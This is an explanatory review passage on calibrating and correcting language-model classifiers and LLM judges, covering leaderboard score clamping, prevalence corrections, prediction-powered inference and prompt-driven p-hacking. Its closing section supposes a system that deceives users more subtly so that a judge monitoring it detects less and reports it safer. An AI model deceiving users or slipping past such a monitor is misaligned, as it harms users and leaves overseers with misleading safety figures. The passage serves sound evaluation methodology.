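Geuter and colleagues then trained four models on 261,561 questions, using log loss and small additions to the weights. Gemma 4 31B's score on OpenDecisions rose from 79.6 to 89.0. They built this test themselves and used it to choose some training settings, including the number of steps. The program that generated a quarter of the test also generated about 28,000 of the training questions, with different random values. Training without these questions lowered Gemma's score by 1.8 points. Another model supplied many of the training targets and was one of three that checked the test's labels.

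The public datasets are a useful check because they were not used to choose the settings. The table shows average accuracy on seven of them and average ECE on six.

| Model | OpenDecisions, Capability | Public datasets, accuracy | Public datasets, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13.0 | 80.1 | 88.0% | 0.066 |
| Gemma 4 31B, untrained | 79.6 | 88.4% | 0.077 |
| Gemma 4 31B, trained | 89.0 | 88.2% | 0.062 |
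| Qwen3.6-27B, untrained | 79.0 | 88.3% | 0.052 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, trained | 86.8 | 89.4% | 0.064 |
| Gemma 4 12B, untrained | 75.4 | 87.8% | 0.080 |
| Gemma 4 12B, trained | 85.0 | 86.3% | 0.065 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, untrained | 63.6 | 76.8% | 0.094 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained | 79.3 | 85.0% | 0.071 |

Training raised Gemma 4 31B's score on OpenDecisions by more than nine points but didn't raise its average accuracy on the public datasets. Some of these datasets are easy, which leaves little room to improve. Still, the gain on OpenDecisions probably overstates the improvement a user would see on an ordinary classification task. The smallest model gained on every measure, as in Li and Wagle's experiments.

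The checking process may also have made OpenDecisions unusually clear-cut. For most questions, Geuter and colleagues required at least two of the three checking models to agree on the answer. This rule removes mistakes, but it probably also removes texts whose answers people would dispute, for which the right score is near 0.5.

Calibrated scores were useful for deciding when to use more computing time. In one test, the trained Gemma wrote out some reasoning whenever its confidence fell below a threshold, then answered again. Capability rose from 89.0 to 92.5 when 16.5% of questions triggered this step. It reached 94.1 when half did, but the average response time grew from 58 milliseconds to about two seconds.

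### Scores that avoid the middle

The software that Geuter and colleagues released with their models deliberately moves any probability of "yes" between 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.199 or 0.801, whichever is nearer. JevBench counts any yes-or-no answer in that range as wrong, even if the more likely answer is correct, so the change protects a model's position on the leaderboard.

It also means the scores are no longer probabilities. Suppose 100 messages each have a spam score of 0.45, and 45 of them are spam. The scores are perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.248. After the change, the same messages all score 0.199, which is too low by about 0.25, and the Brier score rises to 0.311. The change also moves scores of 0.49 and 0.51 far apart and makes scores of 0.21 and 0.49 identical.

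Users can no longer pick out the most doubtful messages for a person to read, because every message has one of only two scores. Thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 also give exactly the same results. A user who needs the probabilities should turn this rule off before storing any scores.

The leaderboard's rule also affects comparisons between models. On OpenDecisions, applying it lowered Jev's Capability from 80.1 to 73.8 and that of StartLux-27B Instant, a rival open model, from 88.5 to 83.1. The trained Gemma's score did not fall, because its software leaves no yes-or-no scores in that range. Gemma's lead over Jev on the official leaderboard, 85.9 to 77.1, therefore partly reflects how the two systems report uncertainty. Because the rule treats uncertainty as an error, it gives developers a reason to build systems that don't report it.

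### A small model without rescaling

Li and Wagle found good calibration without temperature scaling. They numbered the options, began the model's reply with "Best answer: [", and added up the log-probabilities of the tokens that completed each number. On the public JevBench questions, Qwen3.5-4B had an ECE of 0.057 before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the whole model on their broadest training mixture raised this to 0.070, while training only small additions to the weights lowered it to 0.050.

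These differences are too small to interpret on 231 questions. If the answers were spread evenly over ten bins, each bin would hold about 23. In a perfectly calibrated bin with an expected accuracy of 0.80, chance alone would move the observed accuracy by about 0.07 on average. So the untrained model may be better calibrated than its score of 0.057 suggests, and the three versions may not differ in calibration.

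The result also doesn't hold on other datasets. Geuter and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.109 for the same untrained model on their six public datasets, though they used letters instead of numbers. Qwen3.5-4B was still far less overconfident than Gemma 4 31B. It needed temperatures of 1.4 for multiple-choice questions and 1.3 for yes-or-no questions, compared with 6.0 and 7.2 for Gemma. Answers that two popular models score at 0.99 can therefore differ greatly in how often they are right, and you can't tell from the score alone which kind of model produced it.

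### Microsoft's Decision-1

Microsoft released its own decision model in October 2026. *Microsoft-Decision-1* (Jaloza, 2026) presents it as outperforming both language models and other decision models. *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026) reports that Microsoft built the model by further training Qwen3.5-9B, and that there is little independent evidence for the company's claims. Microsoft announced a successor, Decision-1.1, in November (Microsoft, 2026).

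PyTorchKR's *Microsoft, Jev 호환 API의 결정 모델 Microsoft-Decision-1 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, gives some figures for Microsoft's Decision-1 model. On 36 benchmarks that Microsoft selected, Decision-1 had the highest average accuracy, 83.5% against 82.3% for Jev, and ranked third for calibration. On JevBench, which Microsoft doesn't run, its Capability score was 70.8 against Jev's 77.1. Which model ranks higher depends on who chose the questions and how they scored the answers.

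Microsoft's staff also caution that the model's probability isn't the chance that its verdict is right. In *Microsoft-Decision-1 as a judge in Foundry Evaluations*, Kim and Qardahji (2026) used the model to decide whether AI systems' responses met a requirement. A response passed if the model gave it a probability of at least 0.75 of meeting the requirement. Of the 241 verdicts with a probability within 0.15 of this cut-off, 51% were correct, compared with 74% of the others.

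The cut-off, rather than poor calibration, explains most of why only 51% of the verdicts were right. A response with a probability of 0.7 fails, and if that probability is accurate, the verdict is wrong 70% of the time. If calibrated probabilities were spread evenly between 0.60 and 0.90, 82.5% of passes and 32.5% of fails would be right, or 57.5% of all verdicts. With 241 verdicts, the standard error is about 3 points, so the observed 51% is at most slightly worse than the 57.5% expected from calibrated probabilities.

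To check whether the probabilities are calibrated, one would have to count what share of the responses that scored about 0.7 met the requirement. Smith advises companies to test calibration on their own labelled data before they rely on a decision model. A few hundred labels are enough for a first check, and they can then use the same labels to fit a temperature if the model needs one.

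## What goes wrong when the labels are counted or thresholded?

A classifier can label about 95% of texts correctly and still make a rare category look more than three times as common as it is. Suppose 200 of 10,000 messages, or 2%, contain threats. The classifier labels 90% of the threats and 95% of the other messages correctly, so it flags 180 threats and 490 harmless messages. Threats then appear to make up 6.7% of all messages, and only 27% of the 670 flagged messages are threats. The false alarms outnumber the missed threats because there are 49 harmless messages for every threat.

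### Correcting the count

Two error rates are enough to undo this distortion. Sensitivity, another name for recall, is the share of true members of the category that the classifier labels correctly. Specificity is the share of all other texts that it labels correctly. If θ is the true share of the category, the apparent share is

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

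θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the threats, this is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 = 0.02, the true share.

In practice a user has to estimate both error rates from hand-labelled texts, and any error in them carries over to the result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected share:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / (sens + spec − 1)²

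Here n is the number of texts counted, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of hand-labelled texts outside and inside the category. With 100 of each, the standard error of the estimated share of threats is 2.5 percentage points, which is more than the 2% being estimated. Nearly all of this error comes from estimating the specificity on 100 harmless messages, so running the classifier on more messages hardly reduces it. If those 100 messages had given a specificity of 0.97, the corrected share would be 4.3%, and at 0.93 it would be slightly below zero.

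Finding 100 threats in a random sample would also mean reading about 5,000 messages. Someone who had read that many could just report the share that were threats, with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is more precise than counting hand labels alone. Suppose a person labels m random texts, the classifier labels an unlimited number, and sensitivity and specificity both equal q. If the true share is θ, counting the hand labels gives a variance of θ(1 − θ)/m, while the correction gives q(1 − q)/((2q − 1)² × m). With q at 0.9, the correction is more precise only if the true share lies between 17% and 83%, and with q below about 0.85, it is never more precise.

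### Choosing a threshold from the costs

A mail filter has to act on each message, so the costs of its two possible mistakes matter. Let a be the cost of deleting a legitimate message and b the cost of letting spam through. If a message is spam with probability p, deleting it costs (1 − p) × a on average and keeping it costs p × b. Deleting is therefore cheaper when

p > a / (a + b)

A threshold of 0.95 is right for someone who thinks losing a legitimate message is 19 times as bad as receiving spam. If a person can also check a message at a cost of r, checking is the cheapest choice when

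r / b < p < 1 − r / a

With a = 19, b = 1 and r = 0.5, the filter should keep messages below 0.5, delete those above 0.974 and send the rest to a person.

These thresholds work only if the scores are calibrated. Suppose the messages that score 0.98 are spam only 80% of the time. Deleting one then has an expected loss of 0.2 × 19 = 3.8, while keeping it has an expected loss of 0.8. The filter still deletes these messages, which would be the right choice if their probability of being spam were 0.98.

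Calibration doesn't guarantee good decisions. A classifier that gives every message the base rate as its score is calibrated, but no threshold can separate those messages. Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* that even lowering the squared error of the scores didn't necessarily improve decisions about which answers to review. One reason is that improving a score changes a decision only if the score crosses the threshold.

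A threshold that works well for deciding which texts to act on can give the wrong count of texts in a category. Suppose a calibrated classifier gives 100 texts a score of 0.9 and 900 texts a score of 0.1. The category contains 90 + 90 = 180 texts, but counting the scores above 0.5 gives 100, and counting those above 0.95 gives none. Adding up the scores gives the right total, but only if they are calibrated. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that keeping the model's full probabilities instead of only the top label can also make later statistical estimates more precise when people correct those estimates with hand labels.

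### Comparing groups

Researchers often want to know whether a category is more common in one group of texts than in another. If the classifier has the same error rates in both groups, then by the formula for p, the apparent difference is the true one multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). With the error rates above, a true gap of 10 points would look like 8.5 points.

Errors that differ between groups are more dangerous, because they can create a difference that doesn't exist. Suppose 20% of the posts in each of two groups are hateful and the classifier's sensitivity is 90% in both, but it wrongly flags 5% of the harmless posts in one group and 10% in the other, perhaps because of dialect. It will label 22% of the first group's posts as hateful and 26% of the second's. With 5,000 posts per group, this 4-point gap is almost five standard errors, and collecting more posts would make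 the false difference look more certain.

In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) simulated a regression on labels that were 90% accurate. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. The usual formula for these intervals accounts for sampling error but not for the classifier's errors.

### How often the conclusions are wrong

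*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of this problem on real data. It uses 37 annotation tasks from 21 published social science studies, such as judging whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models, from one with 1 billion parameters to GPT-4o, labelled the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. Most of the 199 prompts were zero-shot.

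Baumann and colleagues then tested 2,361 hypotheses that a category is more common in one part of a dataset than in the rest, for example that Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran one regression on the human labels and one on each set of model labels, and compared the conclusions at the 0.05 significance level.

| Source of the labels | False positives | Missed effects | Significant effects in the wrong direction | Overall risk |
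|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The first column is a share of the hypotheses for which the human labels showed no significant difference, and the next two are shares of the hypotheses for which they did. The overall risk is the sum of the three divided by two, which gives both kinds of hypothesis equal weight. The 31% error rate therefore assumes equal numbers of each, and it would be somewhat different in a field that tests mostly real effects or mostly false ones.

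Even where GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion about a real effect, the estimated size of the effect was off by 40% on average. The risk of a wrong conclusion varied widely between tasks, from 5% for detecting humour to over 65%, with some models, for ideology and the framing of issues. On one task, the risk was 50% even for a combination of model and prompt with a weighted F1 of 0.93. Results with p-values near 0.05 were the least reliable, but strong results were sometimes wrong too.

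In *Language Model Hacking*, a blog post on the study, Dallas Card accepts that the choice of model and prompt can change the results a lot, but doubts some of the error rates. The study treats the human labels as correct, although a strong model may be more reliable than some of the annotators. About half of the hypotheses came from automatic splits, such as by text length or the presence of a certain word. Card points out that most of the supposed null effects are probably real but too small to detect in the human-labelled data, so some of the "false positives" may be correct. Random splits would guarantee that no real difference exists, and Card regrets that the study makes little use of them.

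*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which replicates classification tasks from 14 political science studies, also questions the use of human labels as the standard. It argues that a disagreement between a model and a person may come from an ambiguous text or coding rule rather than a model error. It recommends having people review the texts on which several models disagree, and reporting a range of results for the ambiguity that remains. Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which human annotators disagreed, so their tasks should have been clearer than most.

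### Choosing the result by choosing the prompt

The study also measured how often a dishonest researcher could get a misleading result by trying every model and prompt and reporting the most convenient outcome. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no significant difference in the human labels, at least one combination produced a false positive. For 98.1% of the real differences, at least one combination hid the effect, and for 68.3%, at least one reversed its direction. When the researcher could use only the seven best models, a false positive was still possible for 69.7% of the hypotheses with no significant difference.

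The 94.4% figure partly reflects bad labels, but much of it comes from the number of attempts. Eighteen models with five prompts each make 90 combinations. If each had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 99%. The real attempts aren't independent, because they use the same texts, but repeating them still makes a false positive more likely. GPT-4o's average false positive rate of 26%, compared with 8% for random labels, is better evidence that the models' errors are systematic.

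The choice of prompt can change many individual conclusions without changing how often they are wrong on average, just as labels can flip while accuracy stays the same. This is why the prompt can matter so much here even though Baumann and colleagues report that prompt choices account for less than 1% of the explained variance in whether a conclusion was wrong. That figure measures whether one kind of prompt is wrong more often than another on average. Suppose five prompts each lead to a wrong conclusion on 30% of the hypotheses, independently of one another. The prompt explains none of the variance, because all five are wrong equally often. Yet at least one of the five is wrong for 83% of the hypotheses, and a researcher who has seen all five results can report that one.

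The calculation also left out much of a prompt's effect. Its only prompt variables were whether the prompt contained examples and how detailed it was, so two paraphrases with the same level of detail counted as identical. Label accuracy was a separate factor, so any harm a prompt did by lowering accuracy was attributed to accuracy rather than to the prompt. All the factors together explained only 15% of the variance.

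Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their models and prompts before the analysis and report every combination they tried. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) objects that ordinary registration can't stop someone who has already run the analysis privately, which takes minutes once a model is public. It proposes registering the analysis for a model that hasn't been released yet.

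### Correcting with a random hand-labelled sample

Registration prevents cherry-picking but leaves honest errors in place. To remove these, a researcher can have a person label a random sample of the texts, and use it to measure how far the model's labels shift the result. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give this formula for a mean:

estimate = average model label on N other texts + average of (human label − model label) on n hand-labelled texts

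Suppose the classifier flags 6.7% of 10,000 messages as threats. A person reads another 500 random messages from the same source and finds 10 threats, while the classifier flags 33 of those 500. The estimate is

0.067 + (10 − 33) / 500 = 0.021

The estimate is unbiased however bad the classifier is, because the second term measures the classifier's average error on a random sample. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, and the variance is the sum of two parts:

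variance = variance of (human − model) / n + variance of model labels / N

This gives a standard error of 1.0 point. But the 10 threats the person found in 500 messages give an estimate of 2.0% on their own, with a standard error of only 0.6 points. Adding the classifier makes the estimate less precise because the number of false alarms varies more than the number of threats.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which multiplies the model's labels by a weight λ in both terms:

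estimate = λ × average model label on the N texts + average of (human label − λ × model label) on the n texts

At λ = 0 this is the hand count, and at λ = 1 it is the original formula. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, so the researcher can choose the value with the lowest variance, which is about 0.25 for the threats. The next table shows the standard errors, in percentage points, that these formulas give for 500 hand labels, 10,000 further model labels, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

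| Method | True share 2% | True share 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Hand labels only | 0.63 | 2.24 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 1.19 | 1.50 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 1.02 | 1.32 |
| Prediction-powered, best λ | 0.55 | 1.25 |

With the best weight, 10,000 model labels are worth about 140 extra hand labels when the category is rare, and about 1,100 when half of the texts belong to it. However, a researcher has to estimate that weight from the hand labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns that the guarantee of doing no worse than with hand labels alone holds only for large samples, and can fail when there are few hand labels.

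### Design-based supervised learning

The method of Egami and colleagues, design-based supervised learning, uses the same idea but lets the researcher hand-label some texts more often than others. It first trains a small model on the hand labels to predict what a person would say, given the language model's label and anything else known about the text. Each text then gets a new value:

value = prediction, if no person labelled the text

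value = prediction + (human label − prediction) / π, if a person did

Here π is the probability with which the researcher selected that text for hand-labelling. Suppose the prediction for a flagged message is 0.27 and π is 0.05. If the message is a threat, its value is 0.27 with probability 0.95 and 0.27 + 0.73/0.05 = 14.87 with probability 0.05, which averages 1. If it isn't a threat, the two possible values are 0.27 and −5.13, which average 0. Individual values look absurd, but on average they equal the human labels, even if the prediction is poor. The researcher puts these values into the regression in place of the labels. (To keep the predictions honest, the method predicts each text with a model trained on other texts.)

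Being able to choose π helps with rare categories. In the first example, the classifier flagged 670 of the 10,000 messages. If a person reads 250 of those and 250 of the other 9,330, the standard error falls to about 0.3 points, roughly half the best figure in the table for the same amount of reading. The researcher must know π for every text, and it can't be zero, so the method can't be used by someone who hand-labels whichever texts look interesting.

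Egami and colleagues tested the correction by estimating how common each category is from 100 hand labels and zero-shot labels from Flan-UL2, an open model from Google. On a misinformation task, the model was 78% accurate, but counting its labels missed the true share by 9 points, and the 95% interval contained the true share in fewer than 1% of runs. The correction removed the bias, and the interval then contained the true share 96% of the time. The typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the hand labels alone. On a toxicity task where the model was only 57% accurate, the correction again removed the bias, but the typical error was 4.9 points, barely below the 5.0 for the hand labels alone.

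*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) groups both methods into a family that predict first and then correct, and that differ mainly in how researchers sample the hand-labelled texts and train the predictions. All of these methods treat the hand labels as the truth, so they can't correct for a vague definition or careless annotation.

### False positives against missed effects

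Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways to use between 25 and 1,000 hand labels. Replacing some of the model's labels with human ones left the false positive rate at 30% to 38%. Design-based supervised learning reduced the rate considerably. Confidence-driven inference, a related method, selects more of the texts the model is likely to get wrong for hand labeling. It lowered the rate to the intended 5% with as few as 100 hand labels. But these corrections raised the share of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

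This increase arises mostly because the corrected intervals reflect the real uncertainty in the data. An uncorrected regression treats 10,000 model labels as correct observations and produces very narrow intervals. After the correction, those labels may provide only as much information as a few hundred correct observations, too few to detect a small effect. A researcher who worries most about false discoveries should accept that loss, while Baumann and colleagues suggest that uncorrected mixtures may suit work where missing an effect is the greater harm. With a false positive rate above 30%, though, a significant result from such a mixture is little more than a reason to investigate further.

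More surprisingly, using 1,000 hand labels and no model labels gave an overall risk of about 20%, lower on average than any method that used a model. In theory, a well-tuned correction should at least match hand labels alone. Card calls the result a mystery and suspects that a few extreme cases distort the average. Card also cites a study by Eddie Yang and colleagues, in which design-based supervised learning usually became useful only with about 800 to 1,000 hand labels.

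*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) found the opposite. Design-based supervised learning had clearly lower error than prediction-powered inference or the hand labels alone at almost every sample size, although it was sometimes unstable for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. The studies measured different things, since one compared estimates and the other compared whether results were judged significant. The possible gain from adding the model's labels is also small when they agree only loosely with people's, as the 2% column of the table shows, and a few unstable estimates can then outweigh it. It makes sense to compute the hand-only result too and use whichever method gives the narrower valid interval, as long as one sets that rule before looking at the effect.

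### Counting a model judge's verdicts

Developers of AI systems face the same problem when they use one language model to judge another. The judge labels thousands of responses as, say, deceptive or not, and the developer reports the share labelled deceptive. This is zero-shot classification followed by counting. Bad behaviour is usually rare, so false positives can make up much of the count. If the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, a system that never deceives anyone would get a reported rate of 5%. If an update halves the true rate from 2% to 1%, the reported rate falls only from 6.7% to 5.9%.

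Lee and colleagues propose the Rogan-Gladen correction for such reports, together with an interval that accounts for uncertainty in the error rates. They tested it on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two anonymous models answered better. GPT-4.1-mini predicted the votes, and they estimated its error rates from a random tenth of the human votes. The correction brought the estimated win rate closer to the true one for all six models studied. The 95% intervals contained the true rate in 95% to 99% of the trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for the correction to beat counting the human votes alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

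They prefer this correction to prediction-powered inference because its error rates can carry over to new data with a different base rate. Suppose a developer measures the judge on a test set in which half of the responses are deceptive. The judge misses a tenth of the deceptive responses and wrongly flags a twentieth of the others, so its estimate of the deception rate is 2.5 points lower than the human labels give. Prediction-powered inference would add those 2.5 points to the judge's 6.7% from real use, giving 9.2%, which is further from the true 2% than the uncorrected figure. The Rogan-Gladen formula corrects the 6.7% using only the judge's sensitivity and specificity. If these are the same in both places, it gives 2%.

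*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows what happens when they differ. Fiedler had Mistral Large judge two models' answers to biology questions with known correct answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows the estimated difference, with positive numbers favouring Gemma.

| Method | Estimated difference, points | 95% interval |
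|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered, separate hand labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting with shared error rates gave a confident but wrong result, worse than using no correction. The judge was much better at assessing Qwen's answers than Gemma's. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which the formula divides by, was 0.38 for Qwen and only 0.09 for Gemma, and dividing by a small number magnifies errors. Prediction-powered inference gave the right direction for the difference because it relies on the hand labels when the judge is poor, but its interval still did not contain the true difference. On mathematics questions, where the judge's error rates looked similar for the two models, the shared correction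 still showed a clear gap between them, although they were practically tied.

Reusing old error rates could be especially misleading when measuring safety. Suppose a new version of a system still deceives users in 2% of responses, but more subtly, so that the judge's sensitivity drops from 90% to 50%. The judge now flags 5.9% of responses, and correcting this figure with the old error rates gives 1.1%, so the system appears safer because the judge detects less of the deception. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model and reporting them with intervals, along with the correction method and the number of hand labels.

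For rare behaviour, people can also check the judge's flags themselves. If a judge flags 67 of 1,000 responses, they can read all 67 and perhaps find that 18 are deceptive. They can then read a random 200 of the 933 that the judge passed. If none of those is deceptive, the rate among the passed responses is probably below 1.5%, or at most 14 responses. The true rate across all 1,000 responses is then probably between 1.8% and 3.2%, and this estimate doesn't depend on error rates measured on any other model.
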